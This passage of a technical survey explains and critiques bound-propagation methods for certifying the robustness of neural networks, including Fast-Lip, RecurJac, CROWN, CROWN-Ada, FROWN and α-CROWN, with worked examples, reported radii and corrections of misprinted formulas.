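Here w is the combined last-layer row that Fast-Lin also uses for the margin, and Λ⁽ᵏ⁾ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each neuron of layer k that is on and 0 for each that is off. Fast-Lip first runs Fast-Lin to get the pre-activation bounds, which determine the entries for all stable neurons. The entry for each unstable neuron may be 0 or 1.

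The local Lipschitz constant is at most the largest dual norm of this gradient over all on-off patterns, but n unstable neurons have 2ⁿ patterns. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018), which presents a successor to Fast-Lip, cites a proof by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that finding the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient is NP-complete even with one hidden layer.

Finding the worst pattern for a single component of the gradient is much easier. With one hidden layer, component k is the sum of w_r·W⁽¹⁾_rk over the neurons that are on. Fast-Lip splits this sum into three parts:

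- C_k adds the products w_r·W⁽¹⁾_rk of the always-on neurons.
- N_k adds the negative products of the unstable neurons.
- P_k adds the positive products of the unstable neurons.

The component is lowest when only the unstable neurons with negative products are on, and highest when only those with positive products are on. It therefore lies between C_k + N_k and C_k + P_k, and its absolute value is at most

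M_k = max(|C_k + N_k|, |C_k + P_k|).

Fast-Lip then takes the dual norm of these maxima as its bound:

L = (Σ M_k^q)^(1/q),

where q is 1 for an ℓ∞ ball and 2 for an ℓ2 ball. For an ℓ1 ball, L is simply the largest M_k.

The paper misprints both steps. Its two-layer formulas for N_k and P_k, which it calls L and U, add a single weight for each neuron instead of the product of two weights. The algorithm listing in the appendix has the products. The q-norm formula also lacks the exponent 1/q. The missing exponent makes no difference for ℓ∞ balls, but for ℓ2 balls the formula gives the square of the bound. If the correct bound is 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.25, and a radius computed from it could be twice what the proof supports.

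An appendix to the paper gives a simpler bound for one hidden layer. It adds the norm of the always-on part to the norms |w_r|·‖W⁽¹⁾_r‖_q of the unstable neurons' contributions. Weng and colleagues expect this bound to be looser than Fast-Lip's, and it can never be tighter, by the triangle inequality.

### The worked example

In the running example, with two hidden neurons and a margin of 2.1 at the origin, both neurons are unstable at ε = 1. If λ1 and λ2 are their states, the gradient is

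∇g = (λ1 − λ2, λ1 + λ2).

The first component ranges from −1 to 1 and the second from 0 to 2, so the maxima are 1 and 2. For the ℓ∞ ball, L = 1 + 2 = 3, and Fast-Lip certifies a radius of 2.1/3 = 0.7. Fast-Lin certifies 0.934 on the same network, and the exact radius is 1.05.

No activation pattern produces a gradient with an ℓ1 norm of 3. The gradient is (0, 2) with both neurons on, (1, 1) with only the first on, and (−1, 1) with only the second on, and each of these has an ℓ1 norm of 2. The first component is largest in absolute value only when exactly one neuron is on, and the second only when both are, so Fast-Lip adds two maxima that cannot occur together. With L = 2 and a ball of radius 1.05 or more, the guarantee would give the exact radius.

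This particular loss does not occur for an ℓ1 ball, because the relevant gradient norm is the largest component in absolute value, and a single on-off pattern can maximise that component. With one hidden layer, Fast-Lip's L for an ℓ1 ball is therefore the largest gradient norm over all on-off patterns that the pre-activation bounds allow.

### More layers

With more hidden layers, Fast-Lip carries an interval for each gradient entry from one layer to the next. Suppose the input to neuron i in the second layer changes with pixel k at a rate between a_i and b_i, the values of C + N and C + P. If the neuron is always on and has weight w_i in the margin, it contributes between w_i·a_i and w_i·b_i, in reverse order if w_i is negative. If the neuron is unstable, its contribution may also be 0, so Fast-Lip extends the interval to include 0. The sum of the intervals over all neurons bounds the margin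 gradient's component for pixel k. Fast-Lip repeats this step for each further layer.

Fast-Lip applies interval arithmetic to the gradient and, as with interval arithmetic on neuron values, ignores dependencies between neurons. Let h = ReLU(x) be unstable, and let two neurons in the next layer compute ReLU(h + 1) and ReLU(h + 2). Both are always on, and their difference is always −1, so its gradient is 0. Fast-Lip works forwards from the input and bounds the gradient of each neuron between 0 and 1, and the gradient of their difference between −1 and 1. A gradient of −1 would require h to be off for the first neuron and on for the second, which is impossible.

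Weng and colleagues point out that the calculation can also run from the output back to the input. This takes much less computation for a classifier, which has far fewer outputs than inputs. On an MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the forward order carries a 1,024 × 784 matrix of intervals through the layers, while the backward order carries a single row of 1,024 intervals when the margin is the only output. The paper's algorithm listing still uses the forward order.

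The order can also change the bound, and neither order is better on every network. In the example just given, the backward calculation starts with the weights 1 and −1 of the two always-on neurons. These cancel before the calculation reaches h, so it gives the exact gradient of 0.

### The measured radii

Weng and colleagues ran Fast-Lip on MNIST and on CIFAR, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, and averaged the results over 100 test images with random rival classes. The percentages in the table compare Fast-Lip's radii with Fast-Lin's.

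| Network | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ1 radius | Share of Fast-Lin's radius (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 × [1024] | 0.02512 | 0.590 | 5.100 | 81%, 93%, 131% |
| MNIST 3 × [1024] | 0.01236 | 0.270 | 2.260 | 56%, 61%, 87% |
| MNIST 4 × [1024] | 0.00264 | 0.065 | 0.728 | 32%, 34%, 46% |
| CIFAR 5 × [2048] | 0.00030 | 0.0142 | 0.320 | 18%, 19%, 27% |
| CIFAR 6 × [2048] | 0.00007 | 0.0033 | 0.082 | 8%, 8%, 11% |
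| CIFAR 7 × [1024] | 0.00008 | 0.0041 | 0.092 | 6%, 7%, 11% |

Fast-Lip's best result is for ℓ1 perturbations of the two-layer network, where it certifies a radius of 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for a linear program that uses Fast-Lin's bounds for the hidden layer. Fast-Lip took 1.4 seconds per image, ten times as long as Fast-Lin, and the linear program took 48 seconds.

A Lipschitz bound can be tighter than the LP's because it starts from the exact margin at x0, where a linear relaxation is already loose. In the worked example at ε = 1, the true margin at x0 is 2.1, but the triangle relaxation allows a margin of 1.6 there and Fast-Lin's linear function gives 1.35. Fast-Lip's bound falls faster away from x0, but with one hidden layer and an ℓ1 ball, where combining the components adds no looseness, its higher start can be enough to make it the tighter bound.

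The advantage disappears with the third layer. On CIFAR 7 × [1024] in ℓ∞, Fast-Lip certifies a radius of 0.00008 and Fast-Lin 0.00134, while attacks succeed at 0.0218. Weng and colleagues attribute the decline to the last few layers, where neurons are likely to be unstable. Each unstable neuron widens the gradient intervals, and the following layers multiply and add these already too wide intervals. Fast-Lin's backward substitution lets shared terms cancel, so its bounds deteriorate more slowly. Fast-Lip is also slower on the deep networks. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR 6 × [2048], it took 119 seconds per image, while Fast-Lin took 37.

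Weng and colleagues describe both Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip as within a factor of two to three of the exact radius on small networks. For Fast-Lip, this holds only with two layers. On the MNIST 2 × [20] network, it certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0270, while the exact radius found by Reluplex is 0.0777, or 2.9 times as large. On the 3 × [20] network, the certified radius is 0.0142 and the exact radius is 0.0682, or 4.8 times as large.

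Training a network on adversarial examples narrows the relative gap between Fast-Lip's and Fast-Lin's radii. On the four-layer MNIST network, it raised Fast-Lip's ℓ∞ radius from 0.00145 to 0.0505 and Fast-Lin's from 0.00822 to 0.112. Fast-Lip's radius before adversarial training is lower than the 0.00264 in the main results, although Fast-Lin's is almost the same in both. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it may mean that Fast-Lip's radii on deep networks depend on details of the search over ε.

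### Fast-Lip and the norm product

According to Weng and colleagues, Fast-Lip outperforms the product of the layers' weight norms because it bounds the local Lipschitz constant rather than the global one. Their measurements support this for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, where the norm product certifies almost nothing beyond two layers. In ℓ2, however, the norm product does better on two of the six networks. It certifies a radius of 0.177 on MNIST 4 × [1024], compared with 0.065 for Fast-Lip, and 0.0108 on CIFAR 6 × [2048], compared with 0.0033.

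The norm product (0.237) also exceeds Fast-Lin (0.207) on the four-layer MNIST network when the rival is the least likely class. Weng and colleagues tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each network, so this network may have smaller weights than the others.

Fast-Lip's upper bound on the local constant can exceed the norm product, even though the true local constant can never exceed the global one. In the worked example with an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, both neurons are again unstable and the component maxima are again 1 and 2, so Fast-Lip's bound is √5, or about 2.24. The two weight matrices each have norm √2, so their product is 2. Fast-Lip therefore certifies a radius of 0.94, while the norm product certifies 1.05. Fast-Lip treats the components separately, so it loses information about how a layer stretches a whole vector, which the matrix norm measures.

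Both numbers are valid upper bounds, so a program can compute both and use the smaller. Zhang and colleagues classify the norm product as trivial and Fast-Lip's bounds as non-trivial in the CROWN paper's table of methods, which is generous to Fast-Lip for ℓ2.

### RecurJac

Two of Fast-Lip's authors, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, soon addressed its weakness on deeper networks with RecurJac. In the RecurJac paper, Zhang and colleagues write that Fast-Lip gives non-trivial radii only for networks of fewer than four layers. Like Fast-Lip, RecurJac bounds every entry of the gradient, but it makes better use of entries whose sign is known.

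Suppose RecurJac has already established that raising a certain unstable neuron's output can never lower the margin. A pixel's effect through that neuron then has the same sign as the weight between them. RecurJac can therefore fix the neuron in its worst state and merge its weights with those of the neighbouring layer. This leaves a bounding problem for a network with one layer fewer, and RecurJac repeats the procedure. Only neurons whose effect on the margin may have either sign still need intervals. For a network of H layers, RecurJac takes at most H times as much computation as Fast-Lip. The method also covers tanh, sigmoid and other activation functions whose slope lies between 0 and a fixed maximum.

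A second improvement lets L vary with distance from the centre. Fast-Lip uses the constant for the whole ball everywhere, even near the centre, where fewer neurons are unstable. If L(t) is the constant for the ball of radius t, then within distance R the margin can fall by at most the integral of L(t) from 0 to R. In the worked example, L(t) is 2 up to t = 0.5 and 3 beyond it, so for R above 0.5 the margin can fall by at most 1 + 3(R − 0.5). This reaches 2.1 at R = 0.867, up from the earlier certified radius of 0.7, without tighter gradient bounds. Zhang and colleagues approximate the integral from above with 30 intervals.

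On ordinarily trained MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and random rival classes, RecurJac raised the average ℓ∞ radius from Fast-Lip's 0.0237 to 0.0287 with three layers and from 0.0188 to 0.0240 with four. On the adversarially trained four-layer network, it raised the radius from Fast-Lip's 0.0527 to 0.0860. The Fast-Lip figures for ordinary training are far above those of Weng and colleagues, who reported 0.00145 for four layers. The integral cannot fully explain this gap, because the two papers' Fast-Lip figures after adversarial training almost agree (0.0527 and 0.0505). The papers probably used different ordinarily trained networks, so RecurJac's gains are meaningful only relative to the Fast-Lip figures in the RecurJac paper.

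If the adversarially trained networks are indeed similar, Fast-Lin's 0.112 for four layers is still better than RecurJac's 0.0860. RecurJac improves the Lipschitz approach, but these numbers do not show that it does better than bounding the margin directly.

RecurJac improved the Lipschitz constants more than the radii. In small balls, its constants were sometimes a hundred times smaller than Fast-Lip's, though this test used one random image per dataset. On a ten-layer CIFAR network, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds to compute one constant, compared with 2.4 seconds for a method the paper calls "FastLin", presumably a mistake for Fast-Lip.

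### Linear relaxation of the gradient

Later work replaced the remaining intervals with the kind of linear bounds that Fast-Lin uses. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, consider a gradient entry J between a and b, with a below 0 and b above 0, that passes through an unstable neuron. The neuron multiplies J by 0 or 1. RecurJac bounds the result between the constants a and b. Shi and colleagues use two sloped lines:

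−a(J − b)/(b − a) from below, and b(J − a)/(b − a) from above.

The upper line is the same one Fast-Lin uses to bound a ReLU, with J in place of the neuron's input. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. Because the lines depend on J, backward substitution can propagate them through the layers, where shared terms can cancel. RecurJac is the special case in which both lines are horizontal.

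They combine this with branch and bound, which splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen neuron on and one with it off, and bounds each separately. In the worked example, the linear relaxation alone still gives L = 3. After one split on the first neuron, the signs of both gradient components are known, and the relaxation gives L = 2 in each case, which is enough to certify the exact radius of 1.05.

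Shi and colleagues report Lipschitz constants for ℓ∞ balls, not certified radii. On a three-layer MNIST network, averaged over 100 test images, the norm product was 3,257, and RecurJac's bound was 1,091 and took 0.2 seconds. Linear relaxation reduced the bound to 688 in 5 seconds, and a minute of branching reduced it to 397. The gap is wider on larger networks. For a six-layer convolutional network on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the norm product was 87 million, while RecurJac gave 714,000 and linear relaxation gave 25,100.

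Even the last figure is large for certification. If each score can change by at most 25,100 per unit of distance, the margin can change by up to twice that, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.0002. On a similar CIFAR-10 network, the constant was above one million.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes the method of Shi and colleagues as nearly as tight as exact mixed-integer programming. The direct evidence comes from tiny models. On the smallest, linear relaxation gave 12.28 and the exact solver gave 12.13. On the next larger one, the exact solver did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

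Newer methods, like Fast-Lip, use the local ball to restrict what each neuron can do. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes the region each layer can reach, narrows the range of possible slopes for its activation functions, and feeds these ranges into a layer-by-layer matrix calculation. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear bounds on a network's gradient to check functions that are meant to keep a controlled system within safe states.

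*ExLipBaB* (2026) computes the exact local Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network divides the input region into pieces on which it is linear, and the constant is the largest gradient norm on any piece. The algorithm keeps an upper bound for each group of pieces and repeatedly splits the group with the largest bound. Computing the constant exactly is NP-complete, so the number of splits can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

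## CROWN, which chooses the lower slope of each ReLU separately

Fast-Lin encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines of equal slope, and in the running example the lower line causes all the looseness in the bound. CROWN keeps Fast-Lin's upper line, backward substitution and binary search, but chooses the lower line's slope separately. Its version for ReLU networks, CROWN-Ada ("Ada" for adaptive), sets this slope to 0 or 1 for each unstable neuron. On the larger networks that Zhang and colleagues highlight, CROWN-Ada certifies radii 19 to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

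Wong and Kolter's dual already contained the free slope as α, which they fixed at Fast-Lin's value. For ReLU networks, CROWN added a rule for choosing the slope.

### Which lower lines are valid

Fast-Lin's lower line is valid because it passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The same argument covers every line ay with a slope in that range, including 0 and 1:

ay ≤ ReLU(y) whenever 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

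Fast-Lin is the case a = u/(u − l). The slopes 0 and 1 give the two lower edges of the triangle relaxation.

Lower lines outside this family are never better. Moving one of these lines down only loosens the bound. Between y = l and y = u, a line with slope greater than 1 that stays below the ReLU is never above the line y, and a line with negative slope that stays below the ReLU is never above 0.

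CROWN has no such choice for the upper line. Any valid upper line must pass through or above the points (l, 0) and (u, u), so it can't go below the line joining them, which Fast-Lin already uses.

An LP can impose both lower edges of the triangle, but backward substitution has to replace each ReLU with a single linear expression. For this reason, *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024), which applies the same kind of bounds to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, uses one lower line instead of the full triangle.

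### Separate coefficients for the two bounds

CROWN's main theorem holds for any activation function σ that has a linear bound on each side between l and u:

α_L(y + β_L) ≤ σ(y) ≤ α_U(y + β_U).

For an unstable ReLU, the lower line has α_L = a and β_L = 0, and the upper line has α_U = u/(u − l) and β_U = −l. A stable neuron keeps its exact slope of 1 or 0, with β = 0.

The lower bound on output j starts at the last layer with a row Ω_j⁽ᵐ⁾ that has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. To move back from layer k + 1 to layer k, CROWN computes the row

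v = Ω_j⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.

Its entry v_i is the accumulated weight of neuron i, meaning the weight with which that neuron's output enters the bound. The sign of v_i determines the line:

- If v_i ≥ 0, CROWN uses the lower line. The new coefficient is Ω_ji⁽ᵏ⁾ = v_i·α_L, and the correction is Θ_ji⁽ᵏ⁾ = β_L.
- If v_i < 0, CROWN uses the upper line. The new coefficient is Ω_ji⁽ᵏ⁾ = v_i·α_U, and the correction is Θ_ji⁽ᵏ⁾ = β_U.

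The input has no activation function, so the last step is just Ω_j⁽⁰⁾ = Ω_j⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾. The result is

f_j^L(x) = Ω_j⁽⁰⁾x + Σ Ω_j⁽ᵏ⁾(b⁽ᵏ⁾ + Θ_j⁽ᵏ⁾),

where the sum runs over layers 1 to m and the correction for the output layer is 0. The upper function has the same form, with a matrix Λ in place of Ω and the two lines exchanged. As in Fast-Lin, the dual-norm calculation then gives the lowest value of the lower function in the ball and the highest value of the upper one.

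The proof is Fast-Lin's backward substitution with these more general lines.

With Fast-Lin's equal slopes, Λ and Ω both equal Fast-Lin's A. With unequal slopes they differ, so CROWN needs a separate backward pass for each bound. Two outputs may also need different slopes for the same neuron, so CROWN cannot reuse the products from earlier layers as Fast-Lin does. The running time still grows as m²n³. On the networks with three or more layers, CROWN-Ada took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin.

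### The area rule

CROWN-Ada chooses the slope that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. To the left of zero, the gap between them is −ay, and its area from l to 0 is a·l²/2. To the right, the gap is (1 − a)y, and its area from 0 to u is (1 − a)·u²/2. The total is

(a·l² + (1 − a)·u²)/2.

This expression is linear in a, so its minimum between 0 and 1 is at an endpoint. The area is smallest at a = 1 if u is larger than |l|, and at a = 0 if u is smaller. If the two are equal, every slope gives the same area, and CROWN-Ada uses 1.

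With l = −3 and u = 1, Fast-Lin's slope of 1/4 leaves an area of 1.5 between the lower line and the ReLU. The area rule gives slope 0, which leaves 0.5, while slope 1 would leave 4.5. In general, Fast-Lin's area is u·|l|/2, and CROWN-Ada's is half the square of the smaller of u and |l|. The improvement is therefore greatest for neurons whose range is mostly on one side of zero.

In the first hidden layer, l and u are equally far from the neuron's input at the original point x0, so u ≥ |l| exactly when that input is at least zero. CROWN-Ada thus uses the line y if the neuron is on at x0 and the line 0 if it is off. In both cases, the lower line equals the ReLU at x0, whereas Fast-Lin's lower line is too low there unless the neuron's input is zero. In later layers, l and u need not be symmetric around the neuron's input at x0, so CROWN-Ada can use the line y for a neuron that is off at x0,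 or the line 0 for one that is on.

### The running example

In the running example at ε = 1, the two neurons' inputs range from −3 to 1 and from −1 to 3. The first neuron's lower line now has slope 0, and the second neuron keeps its upper line from Fast-Lin:

g ≥ 0 − (3/4)(x1 − x2 + 2) + 3.1 = −(3/4)x1 + (3/4)x2 + 1.6.

In the ball, this function falls at most 1.5 below 1.6, so CROWN-Ada gives a lower bound of 0.1. This equals the true minimum, while Fast-Lin's lower bound was only −0.15.

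The same happens at every larger ε. The first neuron is off at the origin, so its lower line stays at 0. The second neuron's upper line is exact at the corner (ε, −ε), where that neuron reaches the top of its range. The proven minimum is 2.1 − 2ε, so CROWN-Ada certifies the exact radius of 1.05, compared with 0.934 for Fast-Lin.

The upper bound on the same margin gets worse. It uses the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line, whose slope is now 1, for the second. The resulting function is −(3/4)x1 + (5/4)x2 + 2.6. Its coefficients differ from those of the lower function, whereas in Fast-Lin they are always the same. The function's maximum is 4.6, compared with Fast-Lin's upper bound of 4.35 and the true maximum of 3.1. This doesn't affect the certificate, which needs only the lower bound on the margin, but both bounds matter for a neuron in a hidden layer.

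### A network on which the rule does worse

A mirror image of the running example turns this loose upper bound into a loose lower bound. Let

h = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1)

on the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. The first neuron's input exceeds the second's by 2x2 + 2, which is never negative in this ball, so h is never negative either. Its true minimum is 0.

The first neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3, so the area rule picks slope 1. The second neuron has a negative weight and gets the upper line, with slope 1/4. For any slope a on the first neuron, the lower function is

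(a − 1/4)x1 + (a + 1/4)x2 + a − 1/2,

and its lowest value in the ball is −3/4 − |a − 1/4|. The table compares several choices of a. Its last column gives the certified radius for a network whose margin is h + 1.3, with the lines recomputed at each radius.

| Lower slope of the first neuron at ε = 1 | Area under the rule | Proven minimum of h | Radius for margin h + 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (CROWN-Ada) | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.933 |
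| 3/4 (Fast-Lin) | 1.5 | −1.25 | 1.022 |
| 0 | 4.5 | −1 | 1.150 |
| 1/4 (best) | 3.5 | −0.75 | 1.304 |
| True value | – | 0 | 1.650 |

CROWN-Ada's slope leaves the smallest area between the ReLU's upper and lower lines but gives the worst bound. The slope that gives the best bound leaves seven times as much area and isn't 0, 1 or Fast-Lin's value.

The area rule fails here because it uses only one neuron's l and u. The area weights every input of the neuron equally, but the proven minimum depends only on the gap at the worst point of the ball. With slope 1, that point is (−1, −1), where the first neuron's input is −1, so the line gives −1 while the true ReLU outputs 0. The best slope also depends on the other neuron, because the two neurons' dependence on x1 cancels at a = 1/4. No rule that treats neurons one at a time can account for this.

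CROWN-Ada is therefore not guaranteed to beat Fast-Lin on a given image, although it did so on average for every network and norm that Zhang and colleagues report.

### The same rule in DeepPoly

Singh and colleagues, whose DeepZ matches Fast-Lin, arrived at CROWN-Ada's treatment of the ReLU in DeepPoly, a verifier published in 2019. DeepPoly comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving properties of programs by tracking sets of possible values. It bounds each neuron above and below, both by numbers and by linear expressions in earlier neurons. According to *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020), the lower linear bound for an unstable ReLU has slope 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the lower and upper linear bounds.

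DeepPoly also propagates bounds the same way as CROWN. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes how DeepPoly works layer by layer back to the input, replacing each neuron with its lower expression if its weight is positive and its upper expression if it is negative. The same choices produce CROWN's Ω. DeepPoly's last step, as described there, inserts a separate range for each input, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ ball, while CROWN's dual-norm step also covers ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls.

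### When tighter lines give tighter bounds

Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fastened CROWN* when a tighter line around each ReLU is certain to give a tighter bound on the output. Their condition, self-consistency, requires a verifier to use the same pair of lines for a neuron in every calculation that involves it, whether it is bounding the output or an intermediate neuron. Fast-Lin and CROWN-Ada meet this condition because their lines depend only on the neuron's own l and u.

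Lyu and colleagues proved that, under self-consistency, CROWN's bound is the exact optimum of an LP that allows one lower and one upper line for each neuron. With only two lines, the worst output of each neuron is on the lower line if its weight is positive and on the upper line if it is negative, and backward substitution uses the same rule. The LP also requires each neuron's input to stay between l and u, but this adds no information because CROWN derived l and u from the same lines. A solver can therefore improve on CROWN only with more lines, such as both lower edges of the triangle.

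Replacing lines with tighter ones therefore can't loosen a self-consistent bound, because the LP then has fewer feasible points and its minimum stays the same or rises. Lyu and colleagues observed that tighter lines sometimes produce looser bounds when the bounds aren't self-consistent.

In this theorem, one lower line is tighter than another only if it is higher over the whole range between l and u. Lines with different slopes cross at the origin, so every slope from 0 to 1 gives a "tightest" lower line, including Fast-Lin's. The theorem therefore does not imply that CROWN-Ada is better than Fast-Lin, and CROWN-Ada's worse result on h does not contradict it.

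Lyu and colleagues then deliberately gave up self-consistency. Their method, FROWN, lets each neuron choose its own lines for all earlier neurons, so two neurons can use different lower slopes for the same earlier neuron. For ReLU networks, it uses gradient descent to search for the lower slopes from 0 to 1 that give each neuron the best bound. With more than two layers the problem is generally non-convex, so the search may not find the best slopes.

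The gains vary widely between networks. On a 20-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, FROWN raised the average ℓ∞ radius by 31%, from CROWN's 0.0183 to 0.0240, and took 43 seconds per image. With five layers of 100 neurons, it raised the radius by 6%, from 0.0261 to 0.0276. On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, the ℓ∞ gains were 4% with four layers, 1% with six and 9% with eight.

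Lyu and colleagues conclude that deeper networks gain more, but the CIFAR-10 figures for ReLU fit this only loosely. In the ℓ2 norm, FROWN lost 0.6% on the six-layer network. This may be because the search is imperfect, or because they optimised neurons in groups instead of individually as a shortcut on these large networks.

### Optimising the slopes by gradient steps

The successor that came to be known as α-CROWN treats all the lower slopes as adjustable parameters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced it under the name "optimized LiRPA", where LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, their term for methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly. Let L(x, α) be the linear lower function obtained with the slopes α. The best provable minimum is then

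max over α of (min over x in the ball of L(x, α)), with every slope between 0 and 1.

The paper prints a minimum over α here, which would select the loosest bound, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.

The dual-norm calculation gives the inner minimum, and automatic differentiation can then compute its gradient with respect to the slopes. The algorithm moves all slopes a small step in the direction that raises the bound, clips each slope to [0, 1], and repeats.

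On the network h, the proven minimum is −3/4 − |a − 1/4|. Lowering CROWN-Ada's slope of 1 in steps of 0.25 gives slopes of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the bound rises from −1.5 to −1.25, −1 and −0.75. A much longer step could give a slope of −1. That line is above the ReLU for negative inputs, so a bound based on it would not be guaranteed to hold. Resetting the slope to 0 makes the line valid again and gives a bound of −1.

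Every intermediate result is a valid certificate, because the proof works for any slopes between 0 and 1. Poorly chosen slopes only loosen the bound, so the algorithm can stop after any number of steps and keep the best bound so far.

With one hidden layer, the proven minimum is a concave function of the slopes, so a search with small enough steps approaches the best value. With more layers, the slopes multiply each other, so the search may settle on a worse value.

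### Optimised slopes and the LP

When l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the LP with the full triangle. Xu and colleagues attribute this result to Salman and colleagues (2019), who showed that the slopes correspond to variables in the LP's dual. On h, the LP's minimum is also −0.75. It occurs at (0, −1), where the first neuron's input is 0 and the triangle allows the second neuron to output 3/4.

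α-CROWN can do better than an LP whose l and u stay fixed. Earlier slopes also enter the calculation of l and u for later layers, so better slopes can narrow those ranges and shrink the later triangles. An ordinary LP can't adjust l and u in the same way, because treating them as unknowns would make the problem non-linear.

Xu and colleagues show this on one example over 200 steps. With the initial slopes, the bound was far below the one from an LP built with the same hidden-layer bounds, but optimisation quickly raised it above the LP's. A new LP built with the improved hidden-layer bounds then gave a slightly tighter bound than α-CROWN, as expected if the search had not quite reached the best slopes.

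### The measured gain

Xu and colleagues measured the benefit as time to a definite answer, not as an increase in the certified radius. They used bound propagation to bound each on-or-off case in branch and bound. The tests covered three robustly trained convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 with between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs, and a limit of one hour per problem. Average times in seconds were:

| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
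|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP bounds (the baseline, BaBSR) | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Unoptimised slopes, many cases at once | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, one case at a time | 94 | 361 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes, many cases at once | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

Comparing the second and fourth rows isolates the effect of optimising the slopes, which made verification about 50 times faster on the easy problems and about 5 times faster on the hard ones. The true speedup on the harder problems may be larger, because the time limit caps the slower method's average time. Without optimisation, bound propagation on a graphics processor was slower than the LP baseline because its loose bounds required far more splitting.

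The optimisation used 100 gradient steps for the initial problem and 10 for each case after a split. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that each step requires a full backward pass, and describes DeepPoly as the special case with no gradient steps and slopes of 0 or 1.

Even optimal slopes do not make branch and bound complete. Xu and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, with x between −1 and 1. Splitting both neurons creates a case in which the first is off and the second is on. No input satisfies both conditions, but bound propagation does not check for this and computes a lower bound of −1. No unstable neuron remains, so there is no slope left to adjust. Their algorithm therefore occasionally uses an LP to detect and discard contradictory cases.

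### Recent work on slopes

Two papers from 2026 still build on the same family of lines. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* describes CROWN's 0-or-1 rule as a fixed heuristic and notes that looseness from poor slopes compounds through later layers. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* writes α-CROWN as a recursion. The recursion bounds a weighted sum of one layer's outputs by converting it into a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs for each choice of slopes, then taking the largest resulting bound.

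Extending this to other activation functions is harder because both the upper and the lower line may be adjustable. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) argues that existing methods for constructing families of adjustable lines are difficult to apply and often require expert knowledge.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2025) reports that bound propagation works very well when each input can vary independently, as in an ℓ∞ ball. Even with better slopes, though, it gives loose bounds for ℓ2 balls, where a large change to one input leaves less room for the others to change. The paper's method is meant to match the tightness of semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that needs more computation, while using an amount of computation closer to that of bound propagation.

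Choosing different lower slopes cannot solve this, as the function −ReLU(x1) − … − ReLU(x100) shows on the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. All the weights are negative, so the lower bound uses only upper lines and has no lower slope to optimise. Each input can range from −1 to 1, so each upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower bound is −50 − 5 = −55. The true minimum is −10, reached when every input is 0.1. On the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, the same lines give a bound of −100, which is exact.

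## CROWN for tanh, sigmoid, arctan and quadratic bounds

CROWN's theorem requires only an upper and a lower line that enclose the activation function σ between l and u, so σ need not be piecewise linear, smooth or even increasing. Zhang and colleagues restrict the lines to non-negative slopes to simplify the presentation, but negative slopes also work because CROWN checks the sign of each accumulated weight at every layer.

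The paper derives bounding lines for tanh, arctan and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−y)), and mentions that leaky ReLU, ELU and softplus can be handled similarly. Its notation for a line, α(y + β), cannot express a horizontal line at any height other than 0, and β becomes very large when a line is almost flat. Since tanh is almost flat for large inputs, Zhang and colleagues recommend computing the product αβ directly in such cases.

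### Chords and tangents

Tanh, the sigmoid and arctan are S-shaped: convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. A chord joining two points of a convex curve lies above the curve between them, and a tangent lies below it. For a concave curve, the chord lies below and the tangent above. CROWN therefore picks its lines according to where the neuron's range lies:

- If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave. The lower line is the chord between the end points (l, σ(l)) and (u, σ(u)), and the upper line is the tangent at any point d between l and u.
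- If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex. The upper line is the chord, and the lower line is the tangent at any point d between l and u.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line passes through the left end point and touches the curve at some d ≥ 0. The lower line passes through the right end point and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0.

The paper's text wrongly describes the curve as concave on both sides of zero, and it wrongly calls both lines upper bounds for ranges that cross zero. The formulas in its tables are correct.

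When d is free, the midpoint of the range is a natural choice. The area under a line between l and u is the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint. Every tangent to a concave curve is at or above the curve at the midpoint, and the tangent taken there touches it, so that tangent has the least area under it. As with ReLU, minimizing the area does not guarantee the best bound on the margin.

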